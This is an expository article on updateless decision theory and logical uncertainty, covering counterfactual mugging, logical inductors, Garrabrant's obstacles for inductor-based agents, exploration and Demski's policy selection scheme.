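# Updateless decisions under logical uncertainty: the work of Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski

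## Updateless decisions and uncertainty about mathematics

Updateless decision theory is the proposal that an agent should respond to what it learns by following the plan that looked best before it learned anything. To compare plans, the agent needs starting beliefs. These are easy to write down for coin tosses and cards, but it is unclear what they should be for mathematics, where an agent could in principle work out the answers just by thinking. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski worked on this question at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, and found no satisfactory answer.

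### A game about keeping secrets

Demski and Garrabrant introduce updatelessness with a card game in *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey first published as a series of posts in 2018. Alice draws a card at random, High or Low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is High. Alice loses p² dollars whatever the card is. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is Low and (1 − p)² dollars if it is High.

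Bob is scored with a proper scoring rule, so he does best by stating what he really believes. If he believes the card is High with probability q, his expected loss from stating p is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest exactly when p = q. Since Bob will state his true belief, Alice wants him to be as confident as possible that the card is Low. They play once, and Bob is in the next room, so he can't see her face, but he is very good at working out how she reasons.

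Alice looks at her card and it is Low. If she shows it, Bob answers p = 0 and she loses nothing. But if Alice shows Low cards, Bob takes a hidden card to mean High, so whenever she holds a High card he answers p = 1 and she loses a dollar. Her average loss over the two deals is 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob answers p = ½ and she loses (½)², or 25 cents, on either deal. Before the deal, then, Alice would want to commit visibly to hiding her card. Once she sees that the card is Low, keeping that commitment costs her 25 cents.

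The game is equivalent to counterfactual mugging, a problem that Vladimir Nesov posed in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). A trustworthy predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks the agent for $100. On heads it pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has come up tails, and the agent learns of the deal only now. Paying now gains the agent nothing, but before the toss, planning to pay had an expected value of −$100 × 0.5 + $10,000 × 0.5 = $4,950, and planning to refuse had an expected value of zero. An agent that knew about the deal in advance could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 if it refused, to bind itself to paying, but Nesov's set-up rules this out.

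In the card game, the Low card corresponds to tails, and the 25 cents Alice loses by hiding it are her payment. The High card corresponds to heads, where being a player who hides Low cards saves her 75 cents. Bob acts as the predictor just by thinking about Alice. Nobody in the game sets out to reward or punish her, so the problem is harder to dismiss as a trick.

### Policies, priors and the reason for ignoring what one knows

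A policy is a rule that gives an action for every observation the agent might make. "Hide either card" is one policy for Alice, and "show Low, hide High" is another. The prior is the set of beliefs the agent uses to evaluate policies, here an even chance of each card. An updateless agent chooses the policy that looks best under the prior and follows it after the observation, even if another action then looks better. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) points out that an agent loses nothing by choosing among policies, since "do whatever looks best after updating" is itself one of them.

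Wei Dai proposed what became updateless decision theory (UDT) in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai describes an algorithm that has access to its own source code and a weighted list of programs, any of which might be the world. Some of these programs run the algorithm as a subroutine. When the algorithm receives an input, it computes how the programs would run if it returned each possible output, and it returns the output with the highest expected utility. It never removes the programs that its input contradicts and rescales the weights of the rest. Dai writes counterfactual mugging as a short program in which the agent starts with $100. An agent that pays ends up with nothing on one side of the coin and $10,100 on the other, an average of $5,050, while an agent that refuses keeps $100 on both. The difference is $4,950, the same as Nesov's figure. Later versions of UDT choose a whole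 policy at once instead of one output for one input.

All of this depends heavily on the prior. One commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined a second being, No-mega, who pays $10,000 to exactly those agents that would have refused Omega. If the agent expects No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, a policy of paying earns 4,950(1 − p) dollars on average and a policy of refusing earns 10,000p. Paying is better only if p is below about one third.

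The main reason to want an agent to set aside what it knows is reflective stability. An agent is reflectively stable if it would not choose to replace its own decision procedure. Suppose Alice updates on her card and knows that she does. Before the deal she expects to lose 50 cents, so she would pay up to 25 cents for a device that stops her from showing a Low card. If she could edit her own decision procedure, she would not need the device.

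Soares and Fallenstein make the same criticism of causal decision theory, the standard academic theory, which ranks actions by what they cause. They describe an agent about to face an exact copy of itself in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each. Before the copying, a causal agent would rewrite itself to cooperate. After the copying, though its preferences have not changed, it would leave its code alone and defect, because neither copy's choice causes the other's.

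Letting such an agent rewrite itself only partly fixes the problem, because a causal agent would protect itself only against predictions made after the rewrite. Soares and Fallenstein describe a blackmailer who has already studied the agent's original code and who threatens it with a virus that will cost it $150 million unless it pays $100 million. The agent pays even after rewriting itself. UDT avoids this with a further idea, which is that the agent reasons as if it were choosing its algorithm's output everywhere the algorithm runs, including inside the blackmailer's prediction. No one had a fully satisfactory formal version of that idea when Soares and Fallenstein wrote. But the updateless half of UDT does remove the agent's motive to rewrite itself in the card game, since the agent already does what its earlier self would have committed it to do.

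### When the coin is a digit of pi

Someone who knows exactly which program a computer runs can still be unsure of its output. The input may depend on a coin toss they did not see, or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, and they have not worked it out. They could resolve only the second uncertainty just by thinking. This second case is an example of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows.

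Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematical truths. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) illustrates this with the claim φ that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Suppose φ is true. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, as it implies every mathematical truth. The laws of probability require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. A perfect Bayesian reasoner must therefore be as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2, without computing anything. An updateless agent with such a prior has no earlier uncertainty about pi to return to.

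Real agents do have such doubts, and one can build a mugging out of them by replacing Omega's coin with a logical coin, a mathematical fact that is hard to compute. A 2012 LessWrong post, *Should Logical Probabilities Be Updateless Too?*, examines this case. An agent that now gives even odds on the parity of the millionth digit of pi would want its later self to pay Omega, even when that later self has a proof of the digit's parity. To the later self, this looks like handing over money because 2 + 2 = 4. Reflective stability seems to require a permanent "logical prior", under which the agent keeps caring about worlds where arithmetic came out differently. The post's author found that conclusion startling but could not see how to escape it, at least for an agent willing to bet on digits of pi at all.

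The commenters disagreed on whether to pay. One doubted that the problem was well defined, because if the digit is odd, it may be meaningless to ask what the agent would have done after correctly verifying that it was even. Another suggested that Omega could compare proofs, and credit the agent with paying if "the digit is even, so the agent pays" has a much shorter proof than "the digit is even, so the agent refuses". One objection is that an agent should not lose money merely because someone finds a quick way to compute the digit.

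One commenter made the deeper objection that a mathematical discovery differs in kind from seeing a card. An agent that sees a card learns which of its possible worlds it is in, but an agent that finds a proof changes its view of what the possible worlds are, so it may now have reason to value the whole policy differently. This commenter leaned towards refusing. Someone else argued that an agent that can verify that Omega chose the digit fairly has no reason to treat it differently from a coin, however obvious the digit later becomes. The disagreement is over whether finishing a calculation counts as another observation, and UDT as Dai stated it doesn't settle this. Dai called logical uncertainty an open problem and assumed, as a placeholder, a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that would supply the missing probabilities.

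### How a logical inductor works

The algorithm in *Logical Induction* is a serious candidate for that subroutine. A logical inductor gives probabilities to mathematical sentences and improves them day by day, by running a market among simple betting programs. A "day" is one round of computation, and it goes roughly like this:

- A slow theorem-prover adds some newly proved sentences to a finite list.
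- The betting programs, or traders, each submit a strategy for buying and selling shares in sentences, depending on today's prices and all earlier ones. A share is worth $1 if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false.
- The inductor sets a price between 0 and 1 for each sentence, and these prices are its beliefs. A price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%.

A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. For example, if a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, a trader can exploit it by buying one share a day. Until the theorem-prover proves the sentence, the trader can lose only what it has spent on shares. After that, it makes 50 cents a day forever. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit it, where "efficient" means that the trader's running time on day n is bounded by a polynomial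 in n.

A reasoner passes an older test of rationality only if nobody can make a "Dutch book" against it, which is a set of bets on which the reasoner is sure to lose. Only a reasoner who knows all of mathematics can pass, because a bookmaker who knows a theorem that the reasoner doesn't know can make such a book. Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the test by counting only the betting strategies that an efficient program could find.

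A program can find such prices. It lists all the efficient traders and, on day n, combines the first n into one large trader, capping each one's losses and giving less weight to those further down the list. It then searches for prices at which this combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars that day, whichever sentences turn out to be true. The combined trader's total gain therefore never reaches a dollar, so it can't exploit the market. If any single efficient trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, so no efficient trader can.

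The search always succeeds because traders' orders must vary continuously with the price. Without this rule, no price would work for a sentence such as "my price is below 50 cents", because traders would buy it below 50 cents, where it is true, and sell it at 50 cents or above, where it is false. Continuity guarantees a price in between at which they do neither.

In the long run, the inductor's prices converge to a fully consistent probability distribution. If an efficient program can generate a series of theorems, the inductor learns to give them high probability by the time the program generates them, however long their proofs are. If the digits of pi are hard to predict, it learns to give about 10% to the claim that the nth digit is a 7. It also comes to trust its later beliefs over its present ones.

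The guarantees are weak early on. A trader who wins a large sum in the first thousand days and nothing afterwards does not count as exploiting the market, so the definition allows the pricing errors behind those winnings. In the algorithm itself, the millionth trader on the list places no orders before day one million. *Logical Induction* also proves that no computable function can take any provable sentence and any price below a dollar and return a day after which the sentence stays above that price. Such a function would make it possible to test any sentence for provability by checking its price on the right days, because the price of an unprovable sentence settles at a value below a dollar. No algorithm can perform that test for a rich enough theory. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the method as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

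An updateless agent judges its policies by its early beliefs, which are the beliefs that the theory of logical induction guarantees the least about. Attempts in 2017 to build updateless agents on logical inductors ran into problems.

### Beliefs without a fixed prior

There is a second mismatch with UDT. A Bayesian starts from one probability distribution over possible worlds. Each observation rules out some worlds, and the Bayesian rescales the probabilities of the rest. The prior therefore already determines what the Bayesian will believe after seeing any given evidence.

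A logical inductor's prices move when theorems are proved, but also when new traders join, when old ones go broke, and when the inductor has more time to compute, so they do not come from Bayesian updating on theorems alone. In the algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues construct, each day's beliefs are a finite table, and every sentence outside the table has probability 0. Bayesian updating can never raise a probability from 0. So if a sentence first enters the table on day 50 at a price of 60 cents, updating the day-1 table on proved theorems could not have produced that price. If the zeros are instead read as "no opinion yet", then the day-1 table gives no probabilities for most of the questions that come up later.

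Logical inductors keep some Bayesian structure. Conditioning all of an inductor's prices on a new axiom produces a logical inductor for the enlarged set of axioms. However, an inductor's earlier and later beliefs fit together only approximately.

*Embedded Agency* explains what goes wrong when an agent writes down a Bayesian prior over mathematics and updates it on each theorem. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no computable probability distribution can be consistent with a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. A computable prior therefore contains no correct hypothesis, and its probabilities swing wildly as true theorems come in instead of settling down.

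For a Bayesian agent, "what looked best before I learned anything" refers to a single state of belief. A logical inductor has different prices on day 10 and day 1,000, and nothing in its definition marks either set as the prior. Demski and Garrabrant add that Bayesian updating keeps an agent's earlier actions from working against its later ones, and they warn that agents that learn in other ways tend to end up in conflict with their future selves.

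### Where the problem sits

*Embedded Agency* is about agents that are part of the world they act on, and therefore smaller than it. A person playing a video game is outside the game and could in principle hold all of it in mind. Nobody stands in that relation to the real world. Demski and Garrabrant sort the resulting difficulties into four overlapping areas:

- Decision theory asks what it means to choose the best action when the choice is itself a fact about the world.
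- Embedded world-models concern how an agent can represent a world that is too big to fit inside it.
- Robust delegation is the problem of building a more capable successor, or becoming one, without losing the original goals.
- Subsystem alignment is about keeping an agent's own parts from working against it.

Garrabrant and Demski list logical updatelessness among the major open problems of decision theory. It means being updateless about the results of computations as well as about observations of the world. They describe the task as combining the "very nice but very Bayesian world" of Dai's UDT with the much less Bayesian world of logical uncertainty.

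Their discussion of the card game ends with a related worry, that UDT only makes sense if the earlier self can foresee every situation that might arise. A Bayesian prior meets this condition by construction, but an agent smaller than its world has to be able to think of new possibilities as it goes along. Planning ahead is harder even when the earlier self can foresee everything. With two actions and ten yes-or-no observations, an agent that waits for all the observations only has to choose between two options. To plan ahead, it has to choose an action for each of the 1,024 possible sets of observations, which means comparing 2¹⁰²⁴ policies when it has done the least thinking.

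## Two obstacles for agents built on logical inductors

The obvious way to build an agent from a logical inductor is to have the inductor estimate the utility of each action and have the agent take the action with the highest estimate. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, describes two ways this fails. The agent never learns the utility its untaken actions would have produced, and it can't be updateless about the results of computations. Garrabrant states both problems for logical inductors but believes they are more general.

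### An action the agent never takes

Both problems involve a choice between 5 and 10, which an agent that reasons about its own choice can get wrong. In the informal version on the wiki page *5-and-10* (2026), an agent knows that it always takes the larger sum. It supposes that it takes $5, concludes that $5 must be more than $10, and so takes the $5. Agents that choose by searching for proofs can make a similar mistake. If such an agent takes 5, then "if I take 10, I get nothing" is true, because in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. Decision theorists call statements like this spurious counterfactuals.

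In Garrabrant's version, the agent consults a logical inductor on day n and outputs A, which is either 5 or 10. Its utility U is A/10, so taking 5 is worth 0.5 and taking 10 is worth 1. The agent takes 5 if the inductor's expected utility given A = 5 is higher than that given A = 10, and otherwise it takes 10. With some logical inductors, the agent settles on 5 even though 10 is worth more.

To construct one, Garrabrant gives a single trader most of the money in the market at the start. This trader uses ordinary shares to make conditional bets, which are void if their condition turns out false. To bet on X given A = 10, for example, it buys shares in "A = 10 and X" and sells shares in "A = 10" for the same total price. If the agent takes 5, both kinds of share are worthless and the trader breaks even.

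The rich trader uses conditional bets to hold the expected utility of taking 5 near 0.5, which is correct, and that of taking 10 near 0, which is badly wrong. The agent therefore takes 5. The trader's bets about 5 were accurate and its bets about 10 are void, so it loses nothing and can do the same the next day. (If the theorem-prover takes longer than a day to work out what the agent did, the trader can repeat this on more widely spaced days.) A trader with better beliefs about 10 can't profit from them, because its bets on 10 would be void too. The market therefore still meets the definition of a logical inductor.

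Commenters on the post asked how much this example shows. One pointed out that agents with a perfect oracle for provability do not have the problem, which suggested that the fault lay in the approximation rather than the underlying theory. Sam Eisenstat, who also works on logical induction, agreed that provability ideas can fix the simple case. His repair makes the inductor's beliefs on each day consistent under the basic rules of logic ("and", "or", "not") and assigns probability 1 to everything already proved. It is easy to prove that if A = 10 then U = 1. Once this is proved, the inductor's expected utility given A = 10 must be 1, as long as it gives A = 10 a probability above 0, so no trader can push that expectation down to 0.

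Eisenstat did not think this settled the general problem. The reason to use an inductor is to handle decisions where the agent can't prove, with the computing power it has, what each action leads to, and must generalise from experience. In those cases no theorem keeps the price fixed. He hoped more ideas would carry over from proof-based agents, but he expected the general problem to need new ones.

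Another commenter asked whether a trader with nearly all the money was typical of the difficulty. Eisenstat replied that the dynamics of these markets are hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often analyse the worst case instead. He expected problems found this way to correspond to real ones in superintelligent agents, though he called that a difficult question.

### Trying every action at random

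The same commenter proposed adding traders who would bet enough on every action to keep its probability above some minimum. Eisenstat objected that the rich trader's bets on 10 are still void unless the agent actually takes 10, even if the market assigns that action some probability.

In his post, Garrabrant considers an agent that does take each action sometimes. The agent picks a small number ε. If the inductor gives A = 5 a probability below ε, the agent takes 5, and if it gives A = 10 a probability below ε, the agent takes 10. Otherwise it compares expected utilities as before. This is called ε-exploration, and it needs no randomness. Whenever the inductor gives one action too high a probability, the agent takes the other, so the inductor can never learn to predict the exploration reliably. Proof-based agents have a similar device called the chicken rule: if the agent can prove that it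 will take some action, it does something else.

With exploration, the rich trader's bets on 10 sometimes count, and it loses money on them. The agent learns that 10 is better and takes it on all but about a fraction ε of days. The drawback is that it keeps taking actions it believes are bad, which could be disastrous for an agent that makes many decisions. In a talk transcribed as *What Would I Do?* (2020), Garrabrant still described exploration as the best available way to deal with spurious counterfactuals, though he agreed with a questioner that it was "pretty awful". One reader of the talk remarked that people rarely need to explore like this because they assume the world runs on simple rules, so they can work out what an action would do without trying it. A logical inductor makes no such assumption, so it has to learn from real failures.

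Letting ε shrink as the agent gains experience doesn't work if ε shrinks at an easily computed rate, as Garrabrant explained in the comments on the talk. Suppose ε is 1/n on day n, and consider only days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. A trader that buys one share in the neglected action on each of these days, at a price just above ε, spends about 11 cents in total. Traders can therefore keep the exploration rule from ever triggering on those days at a bounded cost, and the agent never corrects its beliefs about the action on them.

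The agent would instead have to explore infinitely often on every easily computed set of days, while the overall share of exploration days fell to zero. Garrabrant thought this was possible, but *A Difficulty With Density-Zero Exploration* (2018) describes a problem that arises when the results come in slowly. The obvious argument that exploration keeps happening relies on a trader that sells shares in "the agent will explore" and gets rich if the agent never does. If the results take a long time to reach the market, the trader's possible debts can grow without limit. If the trader limits its bets to avoid this, it no longer trades enough to get rich.

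### When the prediction matters more than the action

Garrabrant's larger objection to exploration is that it gives an agent two different ways of taking the same action. It may take 5 because 5 looks best, or because the exploration rule fired. The two can differ in running time and, more importantly, in how predictable they are. He shows why this matters by changing the utility to

U = (A + 100·P(A = 5)) / 1000,

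where P is the agent's own inductor. The agent now gets a small reward for taking 10 and a much larger one for being predicted to take 5. If the agent always takes 10, P(A = 5) tends to 0 and the utility tends to 10/1000, or 0.010. If it always takes 5, P(A = 5) tends to 1 and the utility tends to 105/1000, or 0.105. (These figures leave out the small effect of exploration.)

The agent nevertheless learns to take 10. On any given day, P(A = 5) is a fixed number c that the agent can look up. Taking 5 yields (5 + 100c)/1000 and taking 10 yields (10 + 100c)/1000, so 10 is better by 0.005 whatever c is. Exploration confirms this because the inductor can't predict which days are exploration days, so c does not rise on the days when the agent explores into 5. The agent never sees what happens when it takes 5 predictably, so it gives up 0.100 to gain 0.005.

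This is essentially Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave behind a second box containing a thousand. In Garrabrant's version, the predictor knows exactly as much as the agent does. He describes the same failure in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate the agent. Suppose both start out cooperating. When the agent defects at random, the opponent doesn't predict it and still cooperates, so the agent does better by defecting. The agent learns to defect, and the opponent gradually learns to expect this and defects more often too. The agent treats that change as unrelated to its own choices.

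Agents that don't use logical inductors can fail in the same way. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) proved a parallel result for value-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns an estimated value for each action. Such an agent can converge only to a policy that is "ratifiable", meaning that every action the policy chooses is optimal given that the agent follows it. Always taking 5 is not ratifiable in Garrabrant's game, because under that policy P(A = 5) is close to 1 and switching to 10 would earn 0.110 instead of 0.105.

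In *Predictable Exploration* (2017), Demski considered the natural remedy of exploring in a way that others can predict. But if the agent's own inductor can also predict which action the agent will take, its estimates for the other actions are again worthless. Predictable exploration also works badly in games. An agent that predictably cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma encourages the other player to defect, so it would probably learn to defect itself. Demski suggested using an earlier stage of the inductor to explore over policies instead of single actions, which led to his policy selection scheme.

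Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, cite Garrabrant's post to explain why an agent can't simply maximise expected utility using an inductor's probabilities. They accept that randomising would help but don't think rationality should require it. Their own agents don't use estimates for untaken actions. Instead, hypotheses bid in an auction each round, each recommending an option and promising a reward. The highest bidder decides what the agent does, pays what it promised and collects the actual reward. No hypothesis can bid more than it owns, but each receives a small allowance that adds up over time, so the agent can't put off testing a more promising hypothesis forever.

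In the plain 5-and-10 problem, a hypothesis that recommends taking 10 and predicts a reward of 1 is right every time. The agent can therefore reject it only finitely often, so it learns to take 10. But the theory deals only with the reward in the current round, and Garrabrant's other obstacle is about decisions whose benefits fall outside that round.

### A bit that the agent knows and the predictor doesn't

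The second obstacle is a version of counterfactual mugging. The agent knows the value of a bit b, but a much more powerful predictor does not. When b is 1, the agent gets a large reward if the predictor thinks the agent would have taken 5 had b been 0.

Garrabrant gives the agent and the predictor separate logical inductors, P and Q. There is one bit for each day, represented by a sentence that the axioms of arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove, and a fair coin toss decides whether it is true. The agent's inductor knows all the bits up to day n by day n. The predictor's inductor has far more computing power but receives the bits after a very long delay, so it gives today's bit even odds. It also knows exactly what the agent would do if someone fed it a false value of the bit. The utility is

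U = (A + 100·b·Q(A = 5 given b = 0)) / 1000.

An agent that knows b has four possible policies. If the predictor is right about each of them, they earn the following.

| Policy | Utility if b = 0 | Utility if b = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take 10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Always take 5 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.055 |
| Take 5 if b = 0 and 10 if b = 1 | 0.005 | 0.110 | 0.0575 |
| Take 10 if b = 0 and 5 if b = 1 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.0075 |

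The best policy is to take 5 when b is 0 and 10 when b is 1. Taking 5 when b is 0, which corresponds to paying Omega, loses 0.005 on those days and gains 0.100 on the days when b is 1.

The learning agent still settles on always taking 10. When b is 1, the bonus depends on what the agent would have done if b were 0. Its current action can't change that, so 10 is better by 0.005. When b is 0, there is no bonus, and 10 is again better by 0.005. Exploration doesn't help, because the benefit of taking 5 never appears on the day the agent takes it. On a day when b is 0, the agent sees only that 5 earned 0.005 and 10 earned 0.010.

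Knowing b lowers the agent's average earnings from 0.055 to 0.010. Q is powerful enough to predict even the agent's exploration, so if the agent had to act before learning the bit, the predictor would predict 5 whenever the agent explored into 5. The agent would then get the bonus half the time, so taking 5 would earn (5 + 50)/1000, or 0.055, on average, compared with 0.010 for taking 10. Garrabrant writes in his post that the agent would converge to 10 in this variant, but that looks like a slip, because he also reasons that the predictor rewards exploring into 5 and punishes exploring into 10, which would teach the agent to take 5.

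Garrabrant admits that the game may look contrived, but argues that the same thing happens all the time with secrets. Someone who has no secret may still want to keep plausible deniability, for instance by refusing to answer questions they could safely answer. This may hurt them socially but, like Alice's policy of hiding either card, it would let them keep a secret if they had one. He says this is central to poker. If a player bets heavily only on strong hands, opponents soon learn to fold, so it can be worth losing money on a few weak hands to win more on the strong ones.

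Garrabrant is more concerned about reflective stability. An agent that doesn't yet know b, but knows it will take 10 either way, would want to commit to taking 5, so it is not reflectively stable. He considers this a bad sign for any decision theory, and especially for our ability to understand what an agent built on it would end up doing.

### Why universal inductors did not supply a prior

A Bayesian agent using UDT would choose the policy worth 0.0575 in the hidden-bit game, because its prior gives b even odds. A logical inductor has no single prior to use in this way. If b came from a coin toss, a designer could set the even odds by hand. But if b is a digit of pi that the agent has computed and the predictor hasn't, the agent needs a principled set of beliefs in which that digit is still uncertain.

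Garrabrant had already tried to provide one. In *Universal Inductors*, written after *Logical Induction* came out, he defined a universal inductor as a computable sequence of probability distributions over infinite strings of 0s and 1s. The nth basic sentence is "the nth bit is a 1", and the probabilities of such sentences and their combinations must form a logical inductor that is given no theorems.

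Universal inductors remove two of the mismatches with Bayesian beliefs. A universal inductor is a proper probability distribution every day, not only in the limit, and its limiting distribution gives every finite string of bits a probability above zero. *What Are Universal Inductors, Again?* gives a construction. By any given day, the traders have referred only to bits up to some point in the string, so the algorithm finds prices for all strings of that length and treats every later bit as a fair coin toss.

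To get a logical inductor for a mathematical theory, one matches bits to the theory's sentences and conditions the universal inductor on the bits for the sentences proved so far. The same universal inductor can serve for ordinary arithmetic or for set theory, depending on what one conditions on. Before any conditioning, it looks like the state of belief that UDT needs, in which an agent has not yet learned any mathematics.

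Garrabrant used the universal inductor to design an agent with two parts. The first proves theorems, and the second chooses a policy, which assigns an action to every list of theorems the first might produce. The second part chooses the policy with the highest expected utility under the inductor, without conditioning on the theorems. The agent then applies that policy to the theorems it has actually proved.

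He found many problems with this design, one of which affects every proposal of this kind. A universal inductor is uncertain about which mathematical theory it is in, which is different from being uncertain about what a computation will output. For example, a short program can print the digits of pi, but a string that matches pi for a long time and then departs from it takes a longer program. A powerful universal inductor gives much more probability to strings with short programs, so once it has seen enough of the early digits, it is nearly certain of later ones, even if nobody has told it that it is dealing with arithmetic.

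The digits are therefore already in the prior. If Omega bases a counterfactual mugging on one of them, the agent gives almost no weight to the case where the digit is different, so it has no more reason to pay than an agent that has updated. A universal inductor that has run for only a short time can still be unsure about distant digits of pi, but that uncertainty comes from how little it has computed. Garrabrant came to think that being updateless about the choice of theory was mostly a distraction from being updateless about computations. One commenter defended the earlier work, arguing that questions about complete theories had been a useful analogy for questions about long computations.

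## Which earlier beliefs should choose the policy?

If an agent is unsure of a digit of pi only because it has computed so little, the obvious prior to use is what it believed at a stage when it had computed little. Garrabrant took this approach next. An agent can't be updateless about every computation, because choosing a policy is itself a computation. But a designer can give the part that chooses the policy a small, fixed amount of computing power. That part uses whatever it can work out within the limit. The result of any harder computation counts as an observation, and the policy determines how the agent responds to it.

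A policy of this kind could be a table that lists an action for each possible result of the harder computations. Garrabrant noted that a single program can replace the table by running those computations and acting on the results. On his account, logical updatelessness means that a reasoner with very little computing power chooses the program it will run once it has more.

### Son of X

Decision theorists already had a similar idea called "Son of X", the agent that an agent of type X would turn itself into if it could. For example, an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) and knows it will face Newcomb's problem would commit itself to taking only one box, and so become "Son of CDT".

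Garrabrant argued that the two ideas are the same. Any agent that gains computing power over time and can rewrite itself uses its limited early resources to choose the program it will run later. The later agent is updateless because it follows a policy that its weaker self picked before doing the harder computations. It is also Son of X, where X is the rule the weaker self used to choose, because it is what the weaker self rewrote itself into.

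He found this unsatisfying for two reasons. First, Son of X is opaque. To predict what it will do, we have to work out what X would turn into and then reason about that new agent, which we probably understand much less well than X. Second, it is unmotivated, because anyone with a good reason to like the resulting agent would describe it directly instead of as what X turns into. One commenter replied that this is a complaint about theory, not an argument against building X. The commenter argued that if we trust X's decisions, we should trust its decision to replace itself, and if we don't, we are in trouble anyway.

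The argument doesn't settle how much computing power the weaker self should have. If it has too little, its beliefs are noisy and it may choose a terrible policy, but if it has too much, it has already learned the facts it was supposed to be updateless about. Wei Dai had proposed a similar two-step scheme, UDT2, on a mailing list in 2011, and he knew of this difficulty. Garrabrant planned to leave the amount of computation as an adjustable parameter, the stage of a logical inductor, and to prove that the agent does well on sufficiently distant problems if the parameter is high enough. He said this would not solve the problem but might show what a solution would look like.

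### Policy selection

Demski (2017) worked out such a scheme in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, having sketched it in *Predictable Exploration*. To act on problem n, the agent first runs its inductor to an early stage f(n), where f(n) is much smaller than n. If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, for instance, an agent facing problem 1,000,000 consults roughly stage 20. The agent uses its beliefs at that stage to choose a policy, a program that takes the stage-n beliefs as input and returns an action. It then runs the inductor on to stage n and applies the policy.

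Write m for f(n), Pₙ for the inductor's beliefs at stage n, and Πₙ for the list of policies the agent considers. The rules are:

- best(n) = the policy p in Πₙ with the highest Eₘ[U(x) | f(x) = m and policy(x) = p]
- policy(n) = a random member of Πₙ if exploration triggers, and best(n) otherwise
- A(n) = policy(n) applied to Pₙ

Eₘ is the expected utility according to the stage-m beliefs. The first rule refers to a problem x instead of n because n may be too large for the early stage to have beliefs about. If f is a logarithm, writing n takes about m binary digits, and the market at stage m may not yet trade sentences that long. "The problem for which stage m is choosing a policy" is a much shorter description. So that the early stage has good beliefs about such descriptions, Demski assumes a stronger inductor than usual, one that even traders with exponential running time can't exploit.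 The policy can look at the real n when it runs.

The list of policies has to grow so that the best one eventually appears on it. If the list grows too fast, most of the estimates at any stage are inaccurate, and the policy with the highest estimate is likely to be one the market has overrated. If it grows more slowly, a trader has time to find all the policies near the top and bet against them, which corrects the error. Demski thought it likely that some rate of growth works, but he did not calculate that rate.

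In the plain 5-and-10 problem, exploration ensures that the agent eventually learns what each policy earns. The exploration is unpredictable to stage f(n), but a predictor with more computing power can foresee it. The agent therefore also learns what happens when others expect it to follow a given policy, which it could not learn from ordinary exploration.

The scheme also partly answers Garrabrant's complaint about opacity. In the cases Demski had looked at, the good policies were short programs that relied on Pₙ for most of the reasoning, such as "Take the action with the highest expected utility according to Pₙ". In principle, though, the early stage could choose any program, which would be Son of X again.

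Policy selection handles several problems that had seemed to need full logical updatelessness. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent faces Newcomb's problem with a predictor weaker than itself. The predictor can run an inductor only to stage g(n) < n, and it fills the closed box if it is at least 95% confident that the agent will take only that box. An agent that decides using Pₙ can calculate exactly what the predictor did, so it sees no reason to leave the second box and takes both. The predictor therefore learns to leave the closed box empty.

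If f(n) is small enough compared with g(n), the predictor can simulate the computation that chooses the policy, and it responds to the result. At the early stage, the agent can't calculate the predictor's decision, but it can tell that a policy of taking one box is correlated with a full box. So it picks a policy that takes one box just over 95% of the time, and both boxes otherwise. If the predictor instead puts in money in proportion to its confidence, the agent always takes one box.

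In counterfactual mugging with a logical coin, the agent learns to pay as long as the coin is too hard to compute by stage f(n). It also learns to refuse in XOR blackmail, where a predictor sends a letter demanding money if a disaster has happened or the recipient would pay, but not both. Diffractor, a pseudonymous researcher who worked with Demski on turning UDT into an algorithm, gives an example in *UDT1.01* (2024). A house has a 1% chance of termites, which cost $10,000 to remove, and the letter asks for $100. An agent that would pay gets the letter 99% of the time and loses $199 on average. An agent that would refuse loses $100 on average, all of it to termites.

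An agent can know too much even when f is small. Suppose, for example, that a creator inspects an agent's code and runs it only if the agent would predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting to never existing. Policy selection chooses to plant if the inductor's early beliefs leave open whether the agent exists. But if the designer has given the inductor axioms about the agent, or data from the agent's senses, those early beliefs may already imply that the agent exists.

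The scheme fails on a problem called Troll Bridge. The agent gets 5 for staying put and 10 for crossing a bridge, but if it crosses because of exploration, a troll blows up the bridge and it gets 0. If stage f(n) has a proof that crossing leads to 0, it chooses a policy of staying put, so the agent crosses only when exploring, and then it does get 0. The agent can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that if "crossing leads to 0" is provable, then crossing leads to 0. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S" can also prove S. The agent therefore concludes that crossing leads to 0, and from then on it crosses only when exploring.

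Choosing a slower-growing f only delays this, because any f that keeps growing eventually reaches the proof. Demski credited the idea mainly to Eisenstat and had not checked every step. Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, doubted the argument and asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the money traded to make the agent cross. Demski replied that the trader would lose its money once the theorem-prover proved that crossing was bad, at least in inductors that accept proved sentences immediately.

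### How early is early enough?

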